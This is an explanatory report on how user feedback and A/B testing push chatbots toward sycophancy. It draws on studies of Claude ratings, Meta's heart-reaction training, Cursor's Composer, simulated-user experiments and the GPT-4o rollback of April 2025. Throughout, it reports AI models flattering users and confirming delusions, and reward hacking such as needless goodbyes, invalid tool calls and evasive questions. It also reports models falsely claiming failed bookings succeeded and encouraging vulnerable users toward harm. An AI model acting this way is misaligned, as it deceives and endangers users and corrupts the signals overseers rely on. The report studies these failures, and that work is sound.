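Another study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), suggests some caution about the effects on behaviour. In its experiments, even chatbots modified to be more sycophantic than any of the ordinary models tested did not polarise people's choices. Flattery may affect people's views of a personal quarrel more than it affects other decisions. This would not weaken the case that users reward flattery, which depends on their ratings.

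### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, studied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users had given Claude. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, know they are being studied and discuss topics the researchers choose.

The researchers studied conversations that could disempower the user, which they divided into three kinds. In reality distortion, the chatbot might lead someone to a false belief, for example by confirming a delusion. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and in action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions or messages. The researchers rated each conversation's potential for these harms because they usually couldn't see what the user did next.

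Of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, only about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers studied user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the interactions by potential for harm on a four-level scale, and in a check against human labels, more than 95% of its classifications were within one level of the human's. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline.

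This result partly supports the claim that people reward agreement. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's sense of reality. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". However, a user who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may click thumbs-up just because Claude wrote it as asked. That is a reason to worry about using approval as a measure, but it isn't evidence that users like flattery.

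The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. People who seek confirmation may give unusually high ratings whatever answer they receive.

### When users regret the advice

In some conversations, the researchers found signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have made distorted value judgements or acted on distorted advice, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell substantially below the baseline. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then written that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

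This suggests that users rate bad advice lower once they recognise it, but the result covers only those who came back to the same conversation to say so. It is also partly circular, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these conversations, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings stayed above the baseline. Most of these users still held the belief, expressed no regret and couldn't see that the outcome was bad, even though some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them.

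A thumbs-down may well mark a real fault in most cases, and a company would be unwise to ignore a version that attracts many of them. But users can mark only the faults they notice. If an update fixes broken code and also encourages delusions, the fix may reduce the number of thumbs-downs, while the encouragement of delusions may not increase it.

### Warmth and obvious flattery

A chatbot can be kind to someone while telling them they are wrong. If users rewarded only a friendly tone, developers could provide it and keep the content honest.

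Cheng and colleagues kept the content of the responses the same but made the delivery more neutral. According to WTOP's *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that this made no difference, and that what mattered was what the chatbot told people about their actions. Telling participants that the response came from an AI also made no difference, The Decoder reported.

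An answer can be warm without being sycophantic, and the reverse is also true, but the two traits may be harder to separate during training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A developer who tries to make a chatbot friendlier therefore has a reason to test whether it has also become more likely to agree with users.

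Users can also dislike flattery, particularly when it is obvious. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes Reddit users complaining about ChatGPT's "glazing", slang for excessive praise. Some thought ChatGPT had improved, some thought it was as bad as ever, and others thought its flattery had become harder to detect.

In a small test, the site's writer told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed with only part of the claim. When the writer said in a fresh conversation that social media had made people lonelier, the answer began, "Broadly, yes." Both answers were heavily qualified, and a user who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect flattery. The test proves little by itself, because the difference might also reflect the evidence about social media.

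Complaints on Reddit are weak evidence of what most users think. But if people punish flattery only when they notice it, a company that relies on user approval will discourage the obvious kind but not the subtle kind.

### How a slight preference decides a launch

Users' preference for agreement can be too weak to notice in any one conversation and still determine which version wins an A/B test. Suppose users pick the more agreeable of two answers 51% of the time. With about 20,000 choices, a company would have an 80% chance of finding that preference statistically significant. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can easily collect that many.

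A simple formula shows how this affects a comparison between versions. Let Q stand for how well an answer serves the user, G for how agreeable it is, and b for how much users reward agreeableness. If a user's rating is Q + bG, the difference in ratings between a new version and an old one is:

ΔR = ΔQ + bΔG

The new version can serve users worse (negative ΔQ) and still win if bΔG is large enough. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement added about 0.46 points, so an honest chatbot would have had to be nearly half a point better in other respects to match an agreeable one.

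Two successive updates would normally differ less than the chatbots in that experiment, which the researchers had deliberately made different. But updates to a mature product often bring only small improvements in quality, so a small change in agreeableness may be enough to outweigh them. Under the formula, approval is safe to use when two versions are equally agreeable, because ΔG is then zero and the better version wins. A company can know whether they are equally agreeable only if it measures agreeableness separately.

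### What else holds agreeableness down

Developers rarely optimise for approval alone, and Sharma and colleagues tested a score that combines it with other aims. The score came from a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering responses, generated up to 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answer with the highest score. The more answers there are to choose from, the more strongly the scoring shapes the result.

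Even with 32 answers to choose from, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. The raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have suggested a rise, so the other aims in the preference model may have prevented an increase, but they did not reduce the share much. The researchers also used artificial prompts that they had selected for difficulty.

A further objection is that models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models at successive stages of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Much of the sycophancy was already present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often added little or nothing. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used far more data than preference training.

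The result may not apply to every model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 blog post by nostalgebraist titled *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. (Base models have been through pre-training only.)

Users need a chatbot to take in what they tell it, including corrections, and some sycophancy may come from this ability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy made open models much less sycophantic and preserved most of their other capabilities. However, the models also responded less to new information, even corrections from a reliable source. A developer who suppresses agreement too bluntly may get a chatbot that won't admit its mistakes.

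These findings weaken the claim that user approval creates sycophancy, but do much less to weaken the claim that approval helps it persist. Users in an A/B test can still prefer a version that is more agreeable because of its fine-tuning data. Approval may also affect that data indirectly, since developers sometimes use existing models to write the ideal responses, and people's preferences helped shape those models.

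The record is mixed on whether sycophancy has grown steadily as companies collected more feedback, as it should have if approval were the only influence. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, including six of the 11 about sycophancy and deception.

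Models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it was among the faults that faded, but their tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown stronger, one of only three effects in the study to do so. Developers can test for the first fault with questions that have known answers, whereas it is much harder to judge how much praise an essay deserves. That could explain the difference, but Queen and Zou did not test this. They published their analysis as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*.

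In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, every model tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

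## How feedback shapes a model through training and selection

User feedback can change a chatbot in two ways. A company can turn the feedback into a reward signal, so that training makes well-rated kinds of answers more common. The company can also use feedback to decide which finished candidate to launch, even if that feedback isn't used in training. OpenAI did both with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

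A company that A/B tests many candidate models and keeps those with the best ratings is optimising for ratings, just as it would be if it trained on them. This is easy to miss because an A/B test does not change the candidates themselves. If flattery raises ratings, the company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot even if it never uses ratings in training.

Some training methods also work by selection. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-rated one. Developers can show that answer to the user or train the model to write more answers like it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both make a trait more common when answers with that trait are overrepresented among the highest-rated ones. The same logic applies when a company chooses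 between whole models.

Feedback shapes a model more precisely through training than through selection. Training compares answers one prompt at a time, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. In selection, the company accepts or rejects a whole model, and it can choose only from the candidates its developers have made.

### A worked example of training

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a dull short story and asks for its opinion. The model might answer honestly or flatter the user. The developers use a primary reward signal for how accurate and useful an answer is, and a second that predicts whether the user will approve of it.

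| Answer | Primary signal | Predicted approval | Total if approval has 20% of the weight | Total if approval has 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

Honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

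The totals are equal when w is one third. If approval has more weight than that, the flattering answer wins.

The threshold varies from prompt to prompt, so a weight below a third isn't always safe. Here the honest answer leads by 0.2 on the primary signal and trails by 0.4 on approval, so the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4). If the honest answer led by only 0.02 on the primary signal, the threshold would fall to about 5%. This could easily happen with personal advice, so a weight that favours the honest answer to a question about a program could favour the flattering answer to a question about a marriage.

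Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so training shifts the balance between the answers without eliminating the loser. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the odds of a flattering answer change like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the flattering answer's total minus the honest answer's, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model flattered users 20% of the time before training. With equal weights, the gap is 0.1. Training with β = 10 would raise the share of flattering answers to 40%, and β = 30 would raise it to 83%. But if approval had only 20% of the weight, the gap would be −0.08, and training with β = 30 would cut the share to about 2%.

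### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models (preference models that score answers during training) on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

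The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to test the effect of stricter selection. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had given higher scores to agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Whether stronger optimisation makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores higher, and on how often users ask questions where it gives higher scores to agreement.

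Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar effect with opinions. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and told it that the user either liked or disliked each one. They then used an open reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses. The more responses it chose from, the more the feedback depended on the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues found little change in disempowering responses in their similar test, where the scoring also rewarded honesty and harmlessness.

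Papadatos and Freedman also trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. With this penalty, stricter selection made the feedback less sycophantic. In the worked example with equal weights, subtracting 0.1 from the flattering answer's reward would cancel its advantage, so training would leave the share of flattering answers at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of the corrections that stop training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty of this kind changes the trained model's behaviour the least.

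Flattery is hard to detect reliably. Users often only imply their opinions, and an answer can endorse an opinion through what it leaves out. If a detector misses some forms of flattery, training a model against that detector may teach the model to use those forms instead.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from the public. Users of Meta AI could press and hold a message to give it a heart. They did this for only about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly.

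Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention, which it defined as still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after first using it. Users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the result does not show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

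The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. The model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety signal to counteract this.

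To check whether the reward model could predict real behaviour, the team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. This is a strong relationship even with so few versions, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

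However, Meta had not directly trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts. A reward model can predict approval well for ordinary models but become less reliable once a model has learned to score highly on it.

In the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The baseline used only two signals, helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The "moderate" and "aggressive" versions added hearts as a third signal, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. Each signal had its own set of training prompts, so the weights did not work quite as they do in the worked example. Meta then compared the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts in each arm.

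| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain, about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, is less certain than the larger one. The researchers calculated a p-value of 0.034 by treating every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned each user, rather than each prompt, to a version. A few users who gave many hearts could therefore make the result look more certain than it was.

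The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave. In one conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

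If Meta had judged the versions by hearts alone, it would have launched the aggressive one, which had the lowest helpfulness score. An A/B test that uses the same measure as the training can't catch this kind of fault, because the better a model has learned to earn hearts, the better it does in the test, however it earns them.

Han and colleagues consider the method viable if developers balance hearts against other goals. They favour the moderate version, in which they saw no repetitive goodbyes. They suggest that future training reward hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. They write that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but the moderate version's helpfulness score fell by about 5% and its rate of safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points. A company could reasonably accept or reject those losses, depending on what the extra hearts are worth.

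The study found that the answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Training on approval changed the chatbot's manner and made it less helpful. The study didn't measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot also agreed with users more.

### Training on programmers' reactions

Feedback from programmers ought to be harder to game, because they can test the answers. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result on its evaluation sets, and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. At that pace,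 a company could release more than 30 versions in a week, about as long as one careful A/B test usually takes.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are better measures than heart reactions, since people generally delete code that doesn't work.

Composer still learned to game its training rewards. The model reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures went unpenalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

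The other problem was harder to recognise. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often sensible, so no single one would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward to stop that rate from falling.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to do successfully with real users than in simulated tasks, because real users are trying to get something done. They write that if a reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but it assumes developers have already found such a reward, which is the problem they need to solve.

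### A model that targeted vulnerable users

Before Meta and Cursor published these results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on feedback could go much worse. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on both, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

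They created four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, a tool for reserving flights, hotels or tickets always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.
- Users asking for advice were unsure whether to try something risky. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge them towards it.
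- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

In one therapy-style conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model told her this was reasonable to consider.

The researchers first assumed that all users would reward harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. They then had only 2% of users in the therapy setting reward it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

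It could do this because the prompts included information about each user. If the model had had to treat everyone alike, encouraging gambling would have pleased 2% of users and displeased the other 98%, and training would have discouraged it. But the model could tell the two groups apart and get high ratings from both. The gullible users' profiles described them as easily influenced, although the effect also appeared when the researchers left that description out.

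An A/B test based on approval would be unlikely to catch such a model. Most users would see no harmful behaviour, and the vulnerable ones would be more satisfied than before, so approval would go up.

Standard tests often missed the harm too. The researchers used sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harmful behaviour often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users rewarded it, any difference disappeared. The test questions did not describe the kinds of users the model had learned to treat differently.

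### Why the fixes partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The other approach used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this as a fault, and a user would be less likely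 to notice it than a missing reservation.

The researchers also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by claiming that the advice was good for the user. A developer who read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions might have found only expressions of concern for the user, although such text doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer.

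### How much simulated users can show

A language model played the study's users, and the researchers had instructed it to reward the behaviour they were worried about. In the advice setting, users who took the risky action always had a good experience. The booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic, and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be.

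Real feedback is also much scarcer. The researchers could rate every conversation and pick out the best and worst, whereas Meta received hearts on one message in a thousand. Real users also click thumbs-up for many reasons, which should make it harder for a model to learn how to exploit a small group. But a large company collects far more conversations than these researchers did, and a chatbot with memory may have a lot of information about each user.

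The researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, and harmful behaviour increased in all three, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the result depended on a quirk of one small model, but the users in these runs were no more realistic than before.

Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study by Wen and others from the same year, trained models on human feedback and found that they could learn to mislead the people rating them on factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and it didn't test whether a model would single out vulnerable people.

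A model usually has little information about a hired annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation. Shapira and colleagues add that people who rate answers to their own questions may favour ones that repeat their mistakes. They conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt will therefore produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators, but they didn't test this.

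More recent work has studied manipulation without reproducing the training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models on people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. From such experiments, a developer can learn whether a finished model manipulates people, but not whether it learned to do so from their thumbs-up clicks.

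Cursor's experience is closer to a test with real users. Composer learned from real reactions to exploit gaps in its reward. This supports the general claim that models game user feedback, but not the more alarming claim that they learn to find and harm vulnerable people. The simulated study is still a reason to check for that behavior, and its results suggest checking different kinds of users separately.

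### A worked example of selection

A company can avoid all these training problems and still select a flattering model. Suppose its developers have built ten candidates without using any user feedback. The candidates vary in how much they really help people and in how much they flatter them, and these two qualities are independent. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the company's approval metric simply adds them together:

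approval = real value + flattery

Suppose a company tests ten candidate models and launches the one with the highest approval. Each candidate's approval is the sum of its real value and its flattery, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the variances add, the standard deviation of approval is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval is about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above average. Both parts contribute equally, so the winner is on average about 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in real value and 1.09 above it in flattery.

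The company found a better model through the test, but it also unintentionally selected for flattery just as strongly as for real value. If it could have measured real value directly, it would have gained 1.54 standard deviations of value and no flattery. Anyone who checked the winner would usually see a real improvement, because its real value would be below average only one time in 11.

The result depends on how much the candidates vary in each quality. In a mature product, the candidates may be similarly competent but differ noticeably in personality. If flattery varied twice as much as real value, the winner would gain only 0.69 standard deviations of real value and 1.38 of flattery. Selection would then act mostly on personality, even though a unit of value and a unit of flattery raise the metric equally.

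A larger A/B test wouldn't help, because the example has no measurement error and the company always identifies the candidate that users like best.

### How small gains accumulate

Companies usually compare a new version with the current one. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be better or worse than the current model on each quality, with the same spread as before, and the company launches it only if approval rises. Half of the candidates will pass, and a quarter of those will be worse for users than the model they replace, because their gain in flattery outweighed their loss in real value.

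On average, each test adds 0.28 standard deviations of real value and the same amount of flattery, including tests that end without a launch. After ten tests, the chatbot is expected to be 2.8 standard deviations higher on both. This can happen without any single step looking alarming, because each A/B test compares the candidate only with its predecessor, which was itself selected partly for flattering users. None of the tests measures how far the chatbot has drifted since the first one.

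This assumes that each new round of candidates varies as much as the last and that users never tire of flattery. But users may start to object once the flattery becomes obvious, and developers may notice it and train it away. Flattery therefore tends to accumulate, but other forces can offset that tendency, which would fit the weak trend in sycophancy since 2024.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

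The most public argument about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a voting site run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the votes to score each model. A high score attracts publicity, so developers have a reason to submit whichever version voters will like best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

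"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that the highest score among many versions of a model exaggerates how good the winner is, because some of its lead comes from luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

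They also simulated the benefit of testing many versions, but their figures are inconsistent. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was what chance would produce. It also objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. By its own calculation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would inflate the best score by only about 11 points. On the site's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an equally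 good model. Even this advantage would disappear as new people voted.

When a company compares candidate versions of a model, one can come top because of random variation in the votes or because voters prefer it. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, treats only the first as an error, and describes helping developers find the best model as part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helped models optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

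LMArena has the stronger argument about chance, but voters can consistently prefer a model that isn't more useful. Suppose we add random error to the earlier example, so that each candidate's score is the sum of its real value, its flattery and luck, all varying equally. The best of ten would score about 2.66 above the average, with 0.89 coming from each source. Fresh votes would remove the part due to luck but not the part due to flattery, because the new voters would enjoy the flattery as much as the old ones did.

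The dispute shows how many private versions a company may compare on a single measure of approval before the public sees one. Neither side measured how much of the difference between those versions came from quality and how much from style or flattery, so the dispute doesn't establish that Meta or anyone else selected a sycophantic model through the site.

Votes from Chatbot Arena can also become training data. Singh and colleagues found that when data from the site made up 70% of a training mixture, a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how real voters would respond. Even so, the narrow gain is a warning that a model can get much better at one test without becoming more useful in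 general.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena also treats scores published at launch as preliminary. These rules make it harder to win with one model and release another, and they reduce the influence of luck, but developers can still choose the version that voters find most agreeable.

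## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then released it because users in an A/B test liked it. Some staff who tried the new version before launch sensed that something was wrong, but the company decided that their unease was not enough reason to withhold an update that had tested well.

### From release to rollback

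OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The company had not planned to draw attention to the update, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

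Many of the complaints included screenshots. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

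In a more worrying exchange, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the reply: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Screenshots like these show what the model could write, but not how often it did. People share the most striking answers, and a screenshot may leave out earlier messages or personal instructions that influenced the reply. At least one user VentureBeat mentions was only pretending to have paranoid delusions, to see what ChatGPT would do. But OpenAI did not dispute the general pattern.

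OpenAI staff monitored early usage, user feedback and other internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt. The old prompt had told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

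On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about a day. The teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to work out what had happened. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a much fuller one on Friday 2 May.

Users in the A/B test liked a version that the public mocked within days. One possible reason is that test users saw only their own conversations, where a compliment could seem sincere. After the release, people could compare screenshots and see that the chatbot praised strangers just as lavishly. The critics may also have been a vocal minority. OpenAI has not published the model's approval ratings from that weekend, so outsiders cannot tell whether the average user turned against it.

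### What the checks showed before launch

OpenAI put the candidate through its usual checks, with these results:

| Check | What it showed before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reported no failure; the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
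| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None; the launch process did not include one |

The model did well on three checks and raised some doubts on a fourth. But the offline and safety evaluations did not test for sycophancy in any depth, so good results on them were almost no evidence that the model was free of it.

Flattery probably raised the model's A/B test results when it should have lowered them, because users tend to reward agreement. The test was also less independent of the training than it seemed, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Meta's experiment likewise used hearts in both.

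The expert testers were the only people in the process who had both the freedom to notice an unexpected fault and a reason to object to it.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions alone were enough reason to withhold an update that had good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

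OpenAI had reasonable grounds for releasing the update despite the testers' concerns. The testers could not measure what bothered them, and a change in tone can be a matter of taste. A company that held back every update someone disliked would release very little. Microsoft's experiments had also shown that experts are poor judges of which changes will help.

However, the A/B result was a poor reason to dismiss this particular warning. Suppose that one candidate in ten is badly sycophantic, and that testers sense something off in 80% of those candidates and in 30% of the sound ones. (These figures are invented.) Once the testers have raised a concern, the probability that the candidate is badly sycophantic rises from 10% to about 23%:

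(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

Now suppose the candidate also wins its A/B test. If flattery helps, sycophantic candidates might win 80% of the time and sound ones 50%. Provided that the two checks make their mistakes independently, the probability rises again:

(0.08 × 0.8) / (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

The update's success in the A/B test should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about flattery, although it was also evidence that the model was better in other ways. The testers' warning deserved less weight if they had often raised false alarms about earlier updates, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often they had.

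In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said that launching the update was "the wrong call". It wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but that the company was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. It concluded that the testers had been noticing a problem its other measures missed, and that it should have paid closer attention.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the company did not test new models for sycophancy before launch. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made them part of the launch process.

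OpenAI said the gap also existed because people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and the company had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

### What caused the flattery

In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

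One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy by favouring agreeable answers.

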